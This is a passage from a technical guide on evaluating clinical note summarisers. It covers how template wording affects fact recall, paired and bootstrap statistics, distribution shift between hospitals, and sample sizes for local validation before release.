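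The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) is a set of 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions that ask for the same decision. To interpret a change in verdict, the tester also has to know how often the judge's verdict changes when the instructions stay the same. Subtracting that rate can mislead, because a judge that is already inconsistent can't become much less consistent when the wording changes, and so may appear unaffected by it.

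If the judge recognises fewer facts in unfamiliar wording, the tester should replace the judge or have clinicians grade those summaries. A judge from a different model family than the summariser's is also safer, because *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that related models may share blind spots.

### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

When the tester runs each version several times, $s_i$ becomes the share of runs in which the summary states fact $i$ correctly. A majority vote would hide variation between runs. If a fact appears in three of five summaries, the vote counts it as present, but a doctor who sees only one summary has a 40% chance of not seeing it. A majority vote makes more sense for the judge's verdicts, because the hospital can run the judge as often as it likes. Judges in Fox and colleagues' eight designs gave the same note the same verdict in 93.2% of repeat runs.

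Both versions of a note describe the same patient, so the tester can compare them fact by fact. Only facts whose result changed help to show which wording the tool handles better. In the example of four notes, the tool lost four facts after rewording and gained one. If wording had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur with probability

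$$2\times\frac{5+1}{2^5}=0.375$$

The gap of 0.15 could therefore easily be due to chance. This calculation, the exact McNemar test, assumes that the five changes are independent. Facts from the same note often aren't, because one badly handled sentence can affect several of them. To avoid this problem, Fox and colleagues reduced their results to one per consultation before comparing their two detection methods, a single prompt and a critical-fact rule. The prompt flagged 25 consultations that the rule did not, and the rule flagged seven that the prompt did not (*p* = 0.002).

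Notes that share a template aren't independent either. If a tool misreads a sentence in one template, it will probably misread it in every note that contains it. For *n* notes in equal groups of *m*, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent notes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With 200 notes from ten templates and a correlation of 0.3, the test is worth only about 30 independent notes.

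Resampling, also called the bootstrap, takes this into account when estimating the uncertainty of the wording gap:

1. Keep all versions and runs of a patient's notes together.
2. Draw patients at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original. Calculate the wording gap, then repeat the whole draw 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.
3. Do the same again, but draw whole templates instead of patients.
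4. Report both intervals and base the conclusion on the wider one.

With only a few templates, the second interval will be unreliable, so it is better to also show the result for each template. The same procedure works for the missed-change rate.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that wording has no effect, because the test may be too small to detect one. The tester should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, as Xia did with the 3-point margin in the study of patients' speaking styles. The tester can conclude that any effect is too small to matter on these notes only if the whole interval lies within that margin.

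## How can a distribution-shift test separate wording from other differences?

Comparing two wordings of the same note shows whether wording matters for that note. Hospitals often have other evidence, such as a vendor's scores from another hospital or a drop in scores when a new department starts using the tool. Unfamiliar wording could cause such a drop, but the patients, types of note and length of records usually change at the same time.

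### Holding out templates, authors, departments, dates and hospitals

A held-out test scores a tool on a group of notes that were not used to build or adjust it. The tester picks a group whose wording is likely to be unfamiliar, but every way of picking one also introduces other differences.

| Held-out group | What changes besides wording |
|---|---|
| Notes from one template | Type of visit, diagnoses, which facts the template asks for |
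| Notes by some authors | Patients, seniority, how thoroughly the author examines and records |
| Notes from one department | Diseases, types of note, record length, which facts belong in a summary |
| Notes after a certain date | Treatments, season, staff, record software |
| Notes from another hospital | All of the above, plus local abbreviations and the way doctors write summaries |

Holding out a template comes closest to isolating wording, but a tool may do badly on the pre-surgery template because notes on surgical patients are harder to summarise. The result is easier to interpret when two templates serve the same purpose, such as two clinics' own templates for an annual physical examination.

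Holding out authors works best where doctors take patients by rota, because their patients should then be similar. Copying weakens this test, because a note by a "new" author may consist largely of a familiar author's sentences. In the Oregon intensive care unit, half the text in residents' notes was copied. The tester can use TRACE to find copied passages, and should keep all of a patient's notes on the same side of the split.

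A date split is most useful when a hospital has redesigned a template. Suppose fact recall is 0.91 on a clinic's notes from before the redesign and 0.85 on those from after it. In a similar clinic that kept its old template, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.88 over the same period. The redesign accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.06 drop, provided recall would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both clinics. The tester should run all the notes through the same version of the tool, so that a software update can't cause the difference.

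Testing on notes from another hospital changes the most things at once. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of software that removes identifying details from notes, points out that templates, abbreviations and patient populations all vary by site. It also cites tests in which such software consistently did worse at new institutions.

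With a commercial product, the hospital may not know which notes the vendor used for tuning. The tester can still compare results across templates or departments, but can't claim that any of them were absent from the tuning data.

### What a drop in score can contain

In *CLIFT*, Pal (2023) took 12 models trained to answer questions about clinical notes and tested them on new questions about heart disease, medication, obesity, smoking and cancer. The models' F1 scores fell by about 44 to 73 points. The new questions came from a different collection of records and covered selected topics, so the test cannot show how much of the drop was due to wording.

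Pal uses a formula that splits a difference between two test results into three parts. Let $L_Q$ be a model's average error on the original test set $Q$, and $L_P$ its error on the whole population of notes that $Q$ came from. $Q'$ and $P'$ are the new test set and its population. Then

$$L_Q-L_{Q'}=(L_Q-L_P)+(L_P-L_{P'})+(L_{P'}-L_{Q'})$$

The first bracket is the effect of adjusting the model to suit the original test set. The middle one is the effect of real differences between the populations, and the last is the effect of chance in drawing the new test set. A tester who measured the middle bracket exactly would still not know how much of it came from wording.

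Differences in record length alone can produce a performance gap between hospitals. In an invented example, a tool has a fact recall of 0.95 on short records and 0.85 on long ones at every hospital. Its overall recall is 0.93 at a hospital where 80% of records are short, and 0.87 at one where only 20% are. The gap of 0.06 disappears when the tester compares short records with short ones and long with long. The tester can also match records by diagnosis and note type, but the groups soon become small, and matching is possible only on differences that have been recorded.

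Reference summaries can also create a gap. Doctors writing a discharge summary often include decisions that appear nowhere in the earlier notes. Dua, Frederick and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how much two models' summaries overlapped with the doctors'. The overlap was 0.255 and 0.236 for content that the notes supported, but only 0.030 and 0.026 for content without identified support. If doctors at the new hospital add more of that content, a tool will score worse there even if it reads the notes equally well. Scoring summaries against a list of facts drawn from the notes avoids this problem.

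### Moving error thresholds to new data

Error-detection software may also behave differently on new notes. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe CARE, a system that marks likely omissions and unsupported statements in AI summaries for a clinician to review. To find omissions, a language model rates how important each source sentence is and how likely it is that the summary left it out. CARE flags the sentence if both ratings reach their thresholds. The team set those thresholds on labelled documents so that, on average, the flags would miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions. That statistical guarantee applies only to documents from the same population as the labelled ones.

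Bedi and colleagues then deliberately broke that condition by moving thresholds from one dataset to another. They used five datasets: consultation transcripts, hospital-stay records, chest X-ray reports, a private set of discharge records, and scientific articles. In 19 of the 20 possible moves, the thresholds still missed no more than 15% of omissions. The exception was the move from the private discharge records to the hospital-stay records, where they missed 15.5%.

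This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the borrowed thresholds missed more than thresholds set on the same kind of record. On the hospital-stay records, thresholds set on those records missed 10.3%, and the borrowed ones missed about 50% more. On consultation transcripts, thresholds borrowed from X-ray reports doubled the missed share from 5.2% to 10.4%, though it stayed under the target. The system also had a lot of room for error because it flagged so much, including 66% of all source sentences in the private discharge records.

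A change in record length led to a clearer failure. The team set the threshold for flagging unsupported statements on the shorter private discharge records and applied it to the longer ones. At least one unsupported sentence went unflagged in 17.5% of summaries, compared with 12.7% when the team split the records at random. All the records came from the same dataset, so a new hospital's templates can't explain the difference, but patients with longer records may also have been more seriously ill. Bedi and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds again on local examples.

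### Adding text to the same record

A more controlled design changes only one thing in each patient's record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, a November 2026 study led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used this design for summaries of hospital stays. The researchers took 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, an older release of the MIMIC records. Each model received all the notes written before discharge and wrote the hospital-course section, which the researchers compared with the doctor's version.

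They inserted extra notes at random points until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record. There were four kinds:

- summaries of the preceding notes, written by the language model Qwen3.8-27B
- problem lists and assessments copied from earlier notes
- random paragraphs copied from earlier notes
- template text made up of generic and safety wording, with no facts about the patient.

All four kinds went into the same positions at the same length, so the record's added length couldn't explain any difference between them.

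Inserting template text or copied text left the output close to what the model wrote from the original record. Inserting AI summaries made it modestly worse. When inserted notes made up half the record, an LLM judge rated the main model's accuracy 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with template text. The researchers put this difference at about half the variation between repeated runs on one record. But the effect was consistent across all seven models. When inserted notes made up a quarter of the record, each model's ROUGE-L score (another measure of shared wording) was 0.66 to 1.13 points lower with AI summaries than with copied text.

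AI summaries differ from copied text in both wording and content. To separate the two, the researchers had Qwen rephrase each copied problem list while keeping its findings. The table shows the results for the main model, Gemma-4-26B, in percentage points. "Supported statements" are output statements that agree with the doctor's summary.

| Measure | Comparison | 10% inserted | 25% inserted | 50% inserted |
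|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Rephrased minus copied | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| | AI summary minus rephrased | −0.28 | −0.59 | −0.92 |
| Supported statements | Rephrased minus copied | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| | AI summary minus rephrased | −0.6 | −2.9 | −2.7 |

Rephrasing changed almost nothing, so the harm came mainly from what the AI summaries contained. Only two of the 24 differences between rephrased and copied notes (eight measures at three amounts of text) were statistically significant, both barely, and chance alone would produce about one.

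The AI summaries seem to have led the model to write more. With a quarter of the record inserted, its output contained about four more statements when the inserted text was AI summaries than when it was copied text. The share of statements that contradicted the doctor's summary hardly changed, so many of the extra statements may have been true details that the doctor left out.

This is good evidence that template text doesn't always harm a summary. It fits Cahoon and colleagues' finding that deleting template text made little difference to other tasks. But the template text in this experiment contained no patient facts for the models to misread. The experiment therefore didn't test sentences that mix template wording with a patient finding, such as "Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally except for crackles at the left base".

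The rephrasing result has a similar limit, because the inserted notes repeated facts already in the record and the original sentences stayed in place. A model that struggled with the new wording could still have found the fact in the old wording. To test for template reliance, the researchers would have had to reword every mention of the fact. They also ran the rephrased notes on only one model and show the template results for only two, both from the Gemma family.

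### Caregiver style as a misleading cue

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) examines one way writing style can mislead a model. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. If one doctor sees most of the heart patients, a model trained at that hospital can learn to recognise the doctor's writing style and predict heart disease from it. At another hospital, the same style may be unrelated to heart disease.

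The remedy would be to train on versions of each note as different caregivers would have written it. Nobody has those versions, so Feder and colleagues estimated them. They looked for pairs of patients with similar medication and laboratory results who had started with the same caregiver but whose discharge summaries had different authors. For patient $i$ and a new caregiver $c$, the estimate was

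$$\hat{x}_i(c)=x_{i,\text{pre}}+(x_j-x_{j,\text{pre}})$$

where $x_{i,\text{pre}}$ is the embedding of an earlier note about patient $i$. The bracket is the change between the earlier note and the discharge summary of a similar patient $j$, whose summary caregiver $c$ wrote. The method assumes that patient $i$'s notes would have changed in the same way. The bracket also includes any change in patient $j$'s health, so the method depends on having matched the patients well.

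The main clinical results used these estimated embeddings, which people cannot read as notes. In another version of the method, a language model rewrites the text in the style of matching examples. The researchers tested that version on restaurant reviews in which they had created a misleading cue. Adding GPT-4's rewrites to the training data raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75, while rewrites without the matching lowered it to 0.62.

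For the clinical tests, Feder and colleagues trained small models on MIMIC-III and tested them on notes they list as coming from other institutions. The estimated notes improved precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 when the task was to find medical problems, tests and treatments. When the task was to find leftover demographic details, the F1 score rose from 66.9 to 71.9 on the other institution's notes but only from 79.3 to 79.7 on MIMIC-III.

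The extra training examples added no new patients, and generating more text without matching didn't help on the demographic task, so some of the original weakness probably came from the writers' styles. Even after the improvement, the demographic score was 7.8 points lower on the other institution's notes, and other causes could explain much of the remaining gap. None of these models wrote summaries.

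Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, had already shown that a model trained on edited examples can end up learning only the kind of change it sees. They trained models on sentence pairs in which people had changed the right answer by inserting words. On pairs where the change involved negation, these models scored 55%, compared with 69% for models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. The criticism applies only indirectly to Feder and colleagues, whose edits changed the style but kept the right answer. It suggests that a model trained to ignore doctors' styles could still depend on something the rewrites left unchanged, such as the order of the headings.

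Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) later found in *RATE* that language models asked to change one property of a text also change others, for example by correcting typing errors. The unintended changes are more serious in Feder and colleagues' own sample, in which GPT-4 wrote an imaginary discharge summary for pneumonia, then rewrote it as a doctor with a different style might. The rewrite lost the patient's history of high blood pressure, the X-ray findings and the plan for a repeat X-ray. That note could still help train a model to recognise pneumonia, but a tester could not use it to check whether a summary keeps those facts.

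### Dividing the gap between two hospitals

Rewriting can nonetheless help to explain a gap between sites, if the tester checks every rewrite against a fact list. In this invented example, a tool's fact recall is 0.92 at hospital A and 0.84 at hospital B. The tester has a language model rewrite B's notes in A's style, and recall rises to 0.90. The share of the gap that wording seems to explain is

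$$\frac{0.90-0.84}{0.92-0.84}=\frac{0.06}{0.08}=75\%$$

The other 0.02 would come from differences that the rewriting left in place, such as sicker patients or longer records.

"A's style" here must mean A's headings, phrases and sentence patterns, but not A's habits about what to record. Feder and colleagues describe one caregiver who always notes blood pressure and another who rarely does. A model that imitates the first caregiver may invent a reading. If A's examination template includes "No wheezes or rhonchi" and the doctor at B never mentioned either, the rewrite must leave the line out.

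The figure of 75% also assumes that rewriting has no effect of its own. A language model may tidy up a note as it changes the style, which would make the facts easier to find. It may also lose facts. So the tester should have the same model rewrite A's notes in A's own style, and see how far recall moves. If rewriting has the same side effects at both hospitals, the tester can subtract that movement from the improvement at B:

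| Recall on A's notes after rewriting in A's style | Effect of rewriting itself | Part of the gap due to wording | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | +0.02 | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 | 50% |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0.06 | 75% |
| 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08 | 100% |

The same result at B could therefore mean that wording explains half or all of the gap. Without the control, the tester would be comparing A's original notes with B's rewritten ones.

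Rewriting may have different side effects at the two hospitals. If B's notes contain more typing errors, for instance, tidying could raise recall more there. The tester can check this by also having B's notes rewritten in B's own style. If recall on those notes is 0.88, rewriting alone adds 0.04 at B, and A's style adds only another 0.02.

As a different control, Reber and colleagues have the model rewrite a text to change one property, then rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewritten versions. In this example, the tester would turn B's notes into A's style and then back into B's. The advantage is that both versions have been substantially rewritten, whereas a model asked to keep a note's style may barely alter it. But the method assumes that the side effects of the second rewrite don't depend on those of the first. This is plausible for typing errors, which stay corrected,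 but it fails when the first rewrite drops a fact, because the second can't restore it and may drop another. Reber and colleagues tested their method on reward models, which score the answers of other models, not on clinical notes. For notes, a single rewrite in the original style is safer, and the tester should record how much text each rewrite changed.

The CSIRO researchers used a control of this kind in another part of their study, which tested whether an unsupported diagnosis in the record would reach the summary. Qwen rephrased a passage from each record, then added a diagnosis to the rephrased passage as a possibility. The researchers removed the effect of the rephrasing by comparing summaries of the two rephrased versions, with and without the added diagnosis. The added diagnosis appeared in the main model's summary in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's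 main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. The overall quality scores did not detectably change.

Rewriting A's notes in B's style is also worthwhile. If that lowers recall by 0.06 from the 0.94 in the table's first row, while rewriting B's notes in A's style raised recall by only 0.04, wording matters more for A's patients than for B's. The tester should report both figures, because neither is the single correct measure of wording's effect.

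Reporting the percentage of a gap that wording explains can make a small gap look better understood than it is. If the confidence interval for the wording effect runs from 0.01 to 0.07, wording could explain from about 13% to 88% of a gap of 0.08, even before allowing for uncertainty in the gap itself. The tester should report the effect in fact-recall points, with its confidence interval, alongside any percentage.

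### Can a model's internal state reveal the hospital?

A model turns each record into lists of numbers before it produces an answer. If a simple classifier can predict the hospital from those numbers, they contain information that the model could use as a shortcut.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, ran this test on models that predict death in hospital, readmission and sudden deterioration. They used data from four hospital systems and kept one out of training. The classifier identified the right hospital 78.4% of the time for a model first trained to fill in hidden parts of records, and 72.1% for one trained only to make the predictions. For a third model, trained with a penalty for keeping information about the hospital, accuracy was 39.7%. Zhang and Li don't give the chance level, which, with equal numbers of records from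 each hospital, would be 25% for four hospitals or 33% for three.

The penalty also helped at the held-out hospital. Performance was measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model trained only on the predictions scored 0.865 at the training hospitals and 0.819 at the held-out one. With the penalty, the scores were 0.867 and 0.842, so the gap shrank from 0.046 to 0.025, though this result covers only one held-out hospital.

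The classifier may have identified a hospital by its patients or by the tests its doctors order, so this experiment provides little evidence about wording. A correct identification also doesn't prove that the model uses the information in its predictions.

Failing to predict an attribute from a model's internal state doesn't prove the model is safe either. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict patients' recorded race from the internal state of a Llama model that wrote hospital-course summaries. They trained the model to make race harder to predict from its internal state at the last token of the prompt, and a classifier's accuracy there fell towards chance. But race remained much easier to predict from the average over all the prompt's tokens. A vendor that tested only the last token would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

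Most hospitals can't inspect the internals of a commercial product, so a vendor would have to run this test. Repeating the test after rewriting both hospitals' notes in A's style would better isolate the effect of wording. If the classifier could no longer distinguish the hospitals, the original difference was probably in wording. If it still could, the model must also be responding to something else, such as differences between the patients or traces of B's style that the rewriting missed.

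## What should each hospital check for itself?

A test result is an average over the notes tested, and a vendor's test notes may differ from a particular hospital's. In a hypothetical example, a tool has a fact recall of 0.70 on notes from a pre-surgery template and 0.95 on notes from all other templates. If the pre-surgery template supplies 5% of the vendor's test notes, overall recall is 0.94. At a surgical hospital where that template supplies 60% of the notes, overall recall is 0.80.

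### Why a vendor's result may not transfer

Hospitals differ in more than their templates. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, warn that a model may do worse on abbreviations and documentation styles specific to one institution. A prompt tested on one type of note may also work less well on another, because an emergency note and an outpatient therapy note can describe the same problem in very different language. Their tutorial covers software that extracts facts from mental health notes, but a summariser has to process the same notes.

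Settings that clinicians never see can matter too. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a tool that Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) built for a group of London hospitals. The team had to change the cloud service's default content filter because it refused some prompts, classing their language as violent. They also excluded some nursing notes, and they split the longest records into chunks so that GPT-4 could remove repeated information before writing the summary. Each of these choices affects which facts reach the summary, and another hospital might choose differently.

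The way software arranges a request to a model can change the output. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, used small open models to edit admission notes from a hospital in Taiwan. When they moved one Llama model's instructions from a separate system message into the message containing the note, the share of first attempts in an unusable format rose from 1.7% to 7.9%. The model was old and had 8 billion parameters, and these figures measure output format, not clinical accuracy. Still, a vendor could make the same change when connecting its product to a different record system, without anyone at the hospital knowing.

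Kahl and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that Epic's standard prompt should produce similar results at other hospitals. A shared prompt removes one source of variation, but the notes make up most of the input, and they tested the tool within a single health system. The Dutch evaluation of Epic's discharge-summary drafter gives their argument some support. With one prompt for every specialty, the median total scores in 12 departments were between 13.75 and 14.5 out of 15. But most scores were close to the maximum, which makes differences hard to see, and all the departments were in the same hospital.

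### Is local testing worth the effort?

Local testing takes clinicians away from patients. If checking one summary against its source takes 15 minutes, two clinicians who each check 100 summaries will spend a total of 50 hours. Hospitals already struggle to find this time. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* quotes clinicians who said that trial periods ended before they could fully assess the products. Hospitals that run the same test on the same tool also largely repeat each other's work.

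Testing is still necessary when a clinician reviews every draft, because review works best for errors the clinician can see. Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. A doctor who uses a summary to avoid reading 40 pages of notes will not notice that it leaves out a fact that appears only on page 31.

The objection about duplicated work is stronger, but hospitals can avoid much of the duplication by sharing test sets. A 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* shows how this could work. According to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on the same five standardised cases, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that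 the AI scribes' notes were consistently worse. A hospital choosing between those products could use such results instead of testing all 11 itself.

Five cases can't cover every hospital's templates, and vendors can tune their products to cases that become public. It would make sense for a regional or national body to keep a hidden set of cases on general problems, such as negation, left and right, and retracted statements. Each hospital would then test only its own templates, abbreviations and settings.

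Automated checks can also save clinicians' time. Yang and colleagues used software to check whether each output had a valid format, whether repeated runs agreed, and whether numbers and expressions of uncertainty had changed. They propose running such checks first, so that clinicians don't spend hours reviewing an obviously unstable setup. Passing these checks is weak evidence of clinical quality. When the researchers forced the models to use the required format, every output was valid, but the models still differed in how well they preserved numbers.

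### What hospital evaluations have tested

The Dutch study by Mehri and colleagues is one of the most careful evaluations of a commercial summariser. In one week of April 2025, the hospital discharged 1,065 patients, 300 of whom had a finalised letter written by a physician. After exclusions, 292 pairs remained, each with a physician's summary and one by Epic's tool, which used GPT-4o. Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair without being told which summary was which.

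| Measure | Physician's summary | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Median completeness (out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Median correctness (out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median conciseness (out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Both reviewers would trust it | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Average length, with standard deviation | 204 words (114) | 124 words (19) |

The tool may have omitted information because its summaries were all of similar length, whereas physicians wrote much more about some patients than others. Of the 20 AI summaries that scored 2 or less for completeness, half lacked the clinical course and nearly half lacked the management plan.

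The raters did not have the full patient record, so they could notice when one summary contained something the other lacked, but they could not check either against the notes. They could have missed a plausible invented detail, which weakens the finding that the AI summaries contained no hallucinations.

Epic chose and maintained the model, the hospital could not replace it, and the exact prompt is secret. The hospital could still have tested the effect of wording, because rewording a copy of a note doesn't require access to the model or prompt. But the researchers ran each record only once, unaltered, so their study can't show whether wording affected the summaries.

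Oxford University Hospitals tried four scribes (Accurx Scribe, Tortus, Heidi and Lyrebird) between July and November 2025. Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026) reports that 87% of users saved time on administration and almost 70% rated the quality of dictation as excellent or good. HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026) adds that 99.7% of patients consented. These figures help a hospital judge whether staff and patients will accept a scribe. They provide no evidence about how a patient's wording affects the draft, because a clinician who likes a draft can't know what the scribe would have written if the patient had phrased something differently.

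Carenzo and colleagues compared the tool's output with the notes it had summarised. Doctors would have refused to sign 47% of the summaries produced with the first version of the prompt and 18% of those produced with the second. Part of the drop may come from the rating form, which offered "yes, with minor changes" only in the second round. The researchers revised the prompt but did not reword the notes.

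*Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for the second phase of a national evaluation that includes health economics and qualitative research. Researchers so far agree little on how to evaluate digital scribes. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of past evaluations, found no study that used an established, published validation framework.

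### Two published starting points

Saha and Edgcomb published a proposal for a minimum local validation in September 2026. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* is a checklist of 24 items, four of them optional, that researchers should report when they study medical summarisation. An 11-member panel agreed on it unanimously. The checklist is also meant for hospitals that are assessing commercial tools.

| | Minimum local validation | Reporting checklist |
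|---|---|---|
| Task | Extracting facts from mental health notes | Summarising medical text |
| Number of notes | At least 100 from the site | No fixed number, but researchers must justify it |
| Reviewers | Two clinicians, with a kappa of at least 0.70 recommended | At least two independent experts for each review |
| Breakdown of results | By patient subgroup | By clinical complexity |
| Retesting | After a change of model, prompt or type of notes | No item |
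| Test of wording | None | None |

Both are reasonable places to start, but a hospital could follow either one exactly and still miss template reliance, because neither requires results to be broken down by template. The checklist also requires researchers to disclose the full prompt, which the Dutch hospital could not have done.

Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is a poor target when errors are rare. If two clinicians each find a serious error in two of 100 summaries, but only one summary is on both lists, they agree on 98 summaries but have a kappa of 0.49. Mehri and colleagues used Gwet's AC2 instead because most of their ratings were high. A hospital could report how many errors each clinician found and how many both found, then have a third clinician decide on the errors that only one of them found.

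Saha and Edgcomb's test also shows why results for particular phrases matter. One of their models missed two invented patients who had burned or scratched themselves but denied wanting to die. The researchers suspect the model gave more weight to the denial than to the injury. Many mental health templates contain a standard denial of suicidal thoughts, so a hospital should test whether its summariser still reports self-harm when that denial is present.

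### A staged procedure

The two proposals and the methods in earlier sections can be combined into seven steps.

1. List the templates, shortcuts and local abbreviations in the notes that the tool will read, with each template's share of those notes. Record the model version, the prompt version, the output template and the types of note that reach the model.
2. Run the challenge test set on constructed notes, away from patient care. The developers of the scribe in *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* began in a similar way, with role-plays and simulated consultations that gave them 64 assessments before they used the tool in routine practice.
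3. Draw a separate sample of real notes from each common or high-risk template.
4. Fix the acceptance limits in writing before anyone sees a result.
5. Run the tool silently. It writes summaries of current records, but the clinicians treating those patients don't see them and work as usual.
6. Have two clinicians separately compare each summary with its source notes, using a fact list and the same written instructions.
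7. If the tool passes, release it to one or two departments first and monitor it from the first day.

For a scribe, the first step covers the output templates that clinicians can select, and the third step means sampling consultations for each template. A silent run also records patients, so the hospital has to tell them.

The Dutch study was in effect a silent run, because the hospital had switched on the tool only for the research. A silent run lets a hospital see what the tool writes in real conditions without putting patients at risk. It doesn't show whether busy clinicians will correct the tool's errors, which is a reason to start with a small release.

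Acceptance limits might look like this:

| Measure | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Allergies, doses and other critical facts in the challenge test set | No failure that recurs when the tester runs the note again |
| Serious errors in real notes, for each common template | Failure rate probably below 5% |
| Wording gap | Whole confidence interval below 0.05 |
| Missed-change rate | Probably below 5% |

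The numbers are only examples. A hospital may want stricter limits for discharge summaries, which go to doctors who may never have met the patient, than for summaries that the patient's own doctor will read beside the notes. It matters most that the hospital sets its limits before it signs the contract or sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to decide that the failure rate it found, say 7%, is acceptable.

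### How many notes are enough?

If a tool fails on a proportion $p$ of notes, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent notes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for samples of about 30 or more.

| Notes reviewed, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
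|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A perfect result on 100 notes therefore leaves room for a true failure rate of about 3%, or 1,500 faulty summaries a year at a hospital that produces 50,000. One failure in 100 raises the limit to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%. Saha and Edgcomb's results include a similar case. One version of their software found all 100 notes that described suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but the 95% confidence interval for the share it would find went down to 96.3%. (Their interval has two sides, so it is slightly wider than the limit in the table.)

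A hospital can learn almost nothing from a very small sample. Carenzo and colleagues kept nine cases for their final test, and doctors rejected one of the summaries. The 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate ran from 2% to 43%.

How reliably a hospital can test a tool on a rare fact depends on how many of the test notes contain that fact. Saha and Edgcomb suggest that software for flagging self-injury should find at least 85% of cases. If only ten of a hospital's 100 notes describe self-injury, a tool could find all ten and its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%. The hospital would need 19 such notes, with none missed, to be reasonably sure that the tool finds at least 85% of cases.

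A random sample may also include too few notes from a particular template to test the tool on it. A template used in 5% of notes will appear about five times in a random sample of 100, with a 12% chance of appearing no more than twice. Five perfect summaries would still be compatible with a failure rate of 45% on that template.

Suppose the tool fails on 20% of the notes from this template and on no others. Its failure rate across the hospital is then 1%, so a random sample of 100 notes has a 37% chance of containing no failures. If the tester instead draws 30 notes from this template, the chance of seeing no failures is about 0.1%.

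If the tester samples by template, the overall failure rate must be weighted by each template's share of the hospital's notes. Suppose the hospital draws 30 notes from each of ten templates and finds six failures, all on the template above, which accounts for 5% of its notes. The raw rate is 6 out of 300, or 2%, but the weighted rate is 5% × 20%, or 1%. The tester should report both the weighted rate and the result for each template, because the overall rate alone makes the problem look minor.

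Even this sample may contain few of the notes most likely to expose template reliance. If clinicians type an exception into one in ten notes from that template, such notes make up 0.5% of the hospital's total. A random sample of 100 notes has a 61% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 30 from the template will include about three. The challenge test set can include enough exceptions because the tester writes them.

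Larger evaluations have the same limits. The study of physicians' own drafts described by Medical Economics sampled 356 of 7,545 notes and found 94.7% free of significant errors. If 5% of those notes came from one template, the sample would include about 18 of them, and even if all 18 passed, the template's true failure rate could still be 15%.

All these calculations treat notes as independent, so the tester should take no more than one note per patient and spread the sample across authors.

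A hospital with ten important templates would need 590 notes to establish a 5% limit for each, which is probably too many for most hospitals. It could review 59 notes from each of the two or three templates where an error would do the most harm, and 30 or fewer from each of the rest. Clinicians can reuse the notes and fact lists in later tests, so the first round should take the most work.

### What to do when a tool fails

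What the hospital should do depends on how many templates the tool fails on. If the tool misses typed exceptions in one examination template, the hospital can switch it off for notes that use that template and release it elsewhere. The hospital could also change the template, for example by giving abnormal findings their own line, and then test the tool on the new version. If the tool fails on several unrelated templates, the hospital should not release it.

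If a vendor responds to a failure by changing the prompt, the hospital should retest with hidden cases from other templates. It should also repeat the tests that the tool passed before, because a new instruction, such as one to report every abnormal finding, could make summaries longer or crowd out other facts.

A failure found after release takes more work to fix. The hospital has to stop using the tool for the affected notes, find the summaries the tool has already written from them, and have clinicians correct any that could affect care. This is possible only with good records. Saha and Edgcomb recommend logging the note's identifier, the model and prompt versions, and the time of each output. A hospital should also log the source templates.

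If a result falls just outside a limit, it is better for the hospital to review more notes under a rule written in advance than to relax the limit or rerun the test until the tool passes. For example, the rule could require a second sample of fixed size and combine its results with those of the first. Anyone who wants to change the limit should give a clinical reason and test the tool on new notes.

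### Monitoring and retesting

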